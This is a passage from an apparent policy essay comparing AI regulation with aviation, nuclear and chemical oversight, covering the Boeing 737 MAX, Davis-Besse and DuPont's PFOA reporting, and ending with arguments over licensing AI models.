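In December an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in a similar way and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after every other major aviation authority had done so.

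The FAA's order is a serious counterexample to the idea that regulators should try narrow restrictions before suspending a product. It was narrow and quick, but it depended on pilots diagnosing a system they hadn't been told about. A narrow measure is a good substitute for suspension only if it disables the dangerous function. Redirecting every hacking request to an older AI model would meet that test if the redirection works, but warning users to be careful would not.

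The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted until 18 November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, to use two sensors, and the FAA checked the design changes itself instead of delegating that work to Boeing, according to HSToday.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it might fail. They must also report later discoveries or design changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The Act gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do certification work for the agency, and it forbids their managers to interfere with them.

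The reform took time to put into effect. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported the inspector general's view that "much work remains". Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), responded by urging the FAA to implement the Act without delay. The inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to revise the rule for modified aircraft.

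The EU Code's requirement to update a Model Report partly matches the duty to correct earlier submissions. But the Code is voluntary, and a model still in development usually has no Model Report to correct. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the developer decides which modifications are substantial enough to report, as Boeing effectively did with MCAS.

### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed the same day to defer prosecution. The company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the speeds at which MCAS could operate, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) reports that Boeing pointed out that other employees had told other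 FAA officials about the wider speed range.

Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. American Machinist reports that $1.77 billion of this was for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total, was a criminal penalty. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal in December 2024. In May 2025 prosecutors promised not to prosecute if Boeing met new terms, and asked the judge to dismiss the charge.

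The new deal cost Boeing another $1.1 billion. The appeal court's opinion describes the whole amount as fines, but the Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) divides it among fines, compensation and spending on safety. Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant.

O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Insurance Journal (2026). He believed he had no authority to refuse. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit appeal court held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors hadn't violated the families' rights to consultation and fair treatment, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. It declined to rehear the case in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments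 Set To Begin* describes a further $444.5 million fund for the families under the 2025 deal.

The charge against Boeing concerned what it told one FAA group, not the quality of its safety assessment. Prosecutors had employees' messages to prove deception, but Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. If AI law requires developers only to follow their own frameworks, a developer that follows a poor one will also be able to argue that it complied.

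### Davis-Besse and the duty to be accurate

American nuclear operators have a broader duty of candour than Boeing had. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule 10 CFR 50.9 requires everything they tell the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". They must also report, within two working days, any information they identify as having significant implications for public safety, even if nobody has asked for it.

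In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became concerned about cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lids of some reactors. It wanted the most susceptible plants to inspect the tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait for a planned shutdown in 2002. It gave the NRC an account of its past inspections that understated the danger, and the agency agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

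In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding in the pressure. The NRC kept the plant shut for two years, until it was satisfied with the repairs and with FirstEnergy's management.

In 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed fining FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history. The following year the subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to defer a criminal prosecution, and acknowledged that the government could prove the company's employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

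The NRC had also made a mistake. Its inspector general concluded that the agency had in effect demanded proof of danger before it would shut a plant, although the law allowed it to act if it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The cost to FirstEnergy of an early shutdown had influenced the decision. Licensing gives a regulator the power to stop a company, but officials must be willing to use that power on incomplete evidence.

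The nearest AI equivalent to the nuclear rule is the EU AI Act's penalty for misleading information, which probably doesn't cover information a developer volunteers. California's and New York's bans on misleading statements do cover it, at least for catastrophic risk, but they lack the nuclear rule's separate duty to disclose information without being asked.

### Recalculating floods and earthquakes

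An estimate can also become inadequate even if no one misled a regulator. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was prepared for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, but in March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded it. In response, the NRC asked whether American plants were relying on similarly outdated estimates.

On 12 March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required the operators of American power reactors to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards using the methods required for a new plant. Legally, these demands were requests for information under 10 CFR 50.54(f), which operators had to answer under oath, though people often call them orders. The NRC issued separate orders the same day for emergency equipment and other improvements. If a recalculated hazard exceeded the one a plant had been built to withstand, the operator had to carry out further analysis and explain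 what it would do in the meantime.

Bloomberg reported in 2019 that the exercise had found 54 of roughly 60 working plants faced a flood risk beyond what their designs allowed for. Operators paid no penalty merely for having estimated the risk too low, since they had generally used methods that the NRC accepted at the time.

The NRC acted without waiting for doubts about a particular plant, and its approach would be a good model for AI. An AI regulator could likewise require every large developer to retest its current models whenever elicitation methods improve significantly, and could excuse honest errors that the retest revealed. Retesting would close a gap in the EU Code, which exempts unchanged models from the six-month update.

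After finding an error, a regulator may still have to justify making a licensee pay to fix it. Under the NRC's backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, the agency normally has to show that a change to a licensed plant would substantially increase safety and that its costs are justified. The agency doesn't have to show this for changes that bring a plant into compliance with existing rules or that are needed for "adequate protection" of the public. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it could have let the NRC consider cost even when deciding what adequate protection required.

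Suppose a new flood wall would cost $40 million and prevent $1 million a year in expected damage over a plant's remaining 20 years. The wall fails the cost test because its total benefit is only $20 million, even before discounting. But the owner has to build it whatever it costs if the plant needs it for adequate protection, a standard the NRC has never defined numerically.

In January 2019 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted three to two against requiring all plants to protect their emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards. The majority preferred to decide plant by plant under the backfit rule, which limits new requirements on existing plants. They could reasonably argue that a higher hazard estimate doesn't make every plant unsafe. The dissenters also had a good point, because an expensive recalculation achieves little if the regulator leaves the equipment unprotected.

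AI law has no general backfit test. The EU gave models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 two extra years to comply with its rules, but did not exempt them permanently. If legislators adopt a cost test for AI, it should usually be easier to pass than the nuclear one, because a developer can add a filter to a hosted model without rebuilding anything. The filter may still seriously hinder legitimate users.

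### What DuPont did not report

DuPont began using a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, decades before the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, so it never had to satisfy the EPA first that PFOA was safe. The company publicly maintained that the chemical had no known effects on human health.

Section 8(e) of the Act is meant to capture evidence that emerges later. A company must "immediately" inform the EPA if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one of its chemicals presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, though EPA guidance generally allows 30 days. The duty applies even if harm hasn't been proven and the chemical hasn't changed.

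In 1981 DuPont had blood-test results showing that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. By the mid-1980s it had also found the chemical in local drinking water. It reported neither finding to the EPA at the time. The agency learned of them in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents while suing DuPont.

The EPA accused DuPont of failing to report, and the company settled in December 2005 without admitting it had broken the law. It paid a $10.25 million penalty, which the EPA called the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law, and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The $16.5 million total was about $825,000 for each of the 20 years between 1981 and 2001, and less than six hours of DuPont's 2005 sales.

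Other measures did more to protect people. DuPont paid for water filters near the plant, and in 2006 it joined seven other companies in promising to cut PFOA emissions by 95% by 2010 and work towards eliminating them by 2015. A settlement with residents paid for a panel of independent scientists, who used data from about 69,000 people. In 2011 and 2012 the panel found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed in 2017 to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,500 lawsuits, roughly 40 times what the EPA had obtained.

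The EPA has also tried leniency. In 1991 it offered companies fixed penalties, capped at $1 million per company, if they searched their files for studies they should have reported. Companies turned in more than 10,000 studies. This is good evidence that they had been withholding relevant findings and that predictable penalties can get companies to report them, though DuPont stayed silent about PFOA for another decade.

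Under a rule like section 8(e), the developer in the earlier example, which retests its model after release and privately gets a score of 62, would have to tell the regulator. The EU Code asks signatories for something similar, but the state AI laws don't.

An AI version should be more precise than the original. The phrase "substantial risk" left DuPont room to argue that its findings didn't need reporting, and an AI company could make the same argument about a capability. A legislature could instead require a report within a fixed number of days whenever a model's score on a credible test, plus the safety margin, meets or exceeds the published threshold.

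### What these regulators have that AI authorities may lack

The older regimes usually require companies to report trouble before anyone has established how much harm it caused:

| Regime | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | A serious and unexpected side effect | 15 days |
| Aircraft | Certain dangerous failures, malfunctions or defects | 24 hours after the company determines that one has occurred |
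| Nuclear plants | Information with significant implications for public safety | Two working days |
| Chemicals | Information that reasonably supports a finding of substantial risk | 30 days under EPA guidance |
| EU Code | An updated report when the old justification no longer holds | A "reasonable" time, then five business days |
| California and New York AI laws | A critical safety incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

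A regulator that can suspend a product's licence can stop the product without first finding another law that applies. The FAA could ground the Boeing 737 MAX because nobody may operate an airliner commercially without its permission. When the US government wanted to stop access to Claude Fable 5, it had to use export controls. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model without having approved it first, so it already has much of the power that a licence would give it over products on sale.

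Resident inspectors make it harder for a company to control what its regulator sees. The NRC normally stations at least two at each operating nuclear plant. They have a legal right of access, and the agency limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't become too close to the staff. METR's evaluators at Anthropic have a similar role, but their access comes from an agreement with the company. Neither group should be expected to catch everything, since Davis-Besse had resident inspectors while acid was eating through the reactor's lid.

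Common test methods let a regulator compare results from different companies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes standard tests for chemicals, and its members accept results from one another's laboratories if the work meets agreed rules. AI testers can get very different scores from the same model on the same tasks, as METR and Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 3.6. Standard settings for tools, attempts and computing power would make such scores comparable. But the scores could mislead if the standard fell behind what attackers can do, so a regulator would also need to require tests that use the best available elicitation.

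Decades of failure data help regulators judge whether an accident is a fluke. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, airliners worldwide were averaging one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Suppose a new type of aircraft has made 500,000 flights. At one crash per 2.5 million flights, the expected number is 0.2, and the chance of at least one crash is

1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%.

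The chance of at least two is

1 − 1.2 × e^(−0.2) ≈ 1.8%.

One crash would be weak statistical evidence that an aircraft type is unusually dangerous. A regulator that wanted strong statistical evidence would have to wait for a second crash. The flight recorder is more useful because it can reveal a faulty system after a single accident, as it did after the Lion Air crash.

Nobody knows the normal rate at which AI models contribute to serious cyberattacks, so the same calculation isn't possible. But developers keep logs of how people use their hosted models. Requiring them to preserve those logs after an incident would give investigators something like a flight recorder long before there are enough incidents to calculate that rate.

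### Is licensing too slow or too narrow for AI?

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to take the licence away. The obvious objection is that licensing would be too slow. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and got it in March 2017, even though the aircraft was a modification of an existing one. An AI developer may release several models in a year. If each had to wait even 12 months, users would get models already out of date, and people in countries without licensing would get better ones sooner.

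Licensing may also be too narrow. The FDA approves a drug for stated uses, and trials can test those uses one at a time. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and does thousands of other things, some of which nobody thought of before release. Approval might reassure the public about all of a model's uses when officials had checked only a few dangers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in 2023 that licensing would also concentrate AI in a few companies and become harder to enforce as training costs fell.

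Supporters can reply that a regulator doesn't have to review every use. Doctors in the United States may prescribe a drug for purposes the FDA hasn't approved, and the agency relies partly on evidence gathered after approval to find dangers it missed. An AI licence could cover only a few severe risks, such as biological weapons and autonomous hacking. The regulator could also license the developer rather than each model. A company with sound testing and security could then release new models without waiting for approval, as long as it reported its test results and accepted inspections.

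The FAA delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists and that some of its engineers had limited experience with key technology. The panel didn't consider delegation unsafe in itself, but it thought the regulator had to be able to check the work. An AI regulator would have even more trouble hiring experts than the FAA, and might also end up relying on the companies' own staff.

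For hosted models, a regulator would therefore do better to start with powers to order tests, demand accurate answers and suspend a model before the evidence is complete than with approval before every release. Companies could still launch quickly, but they would know that they could lose access to the market if their capability estimates were weak.

A delay of several months is much easier to justify when a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that comes close to a severe capability threshold. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw every copy from use the way the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, so the only effective time to stop the model is before publication.
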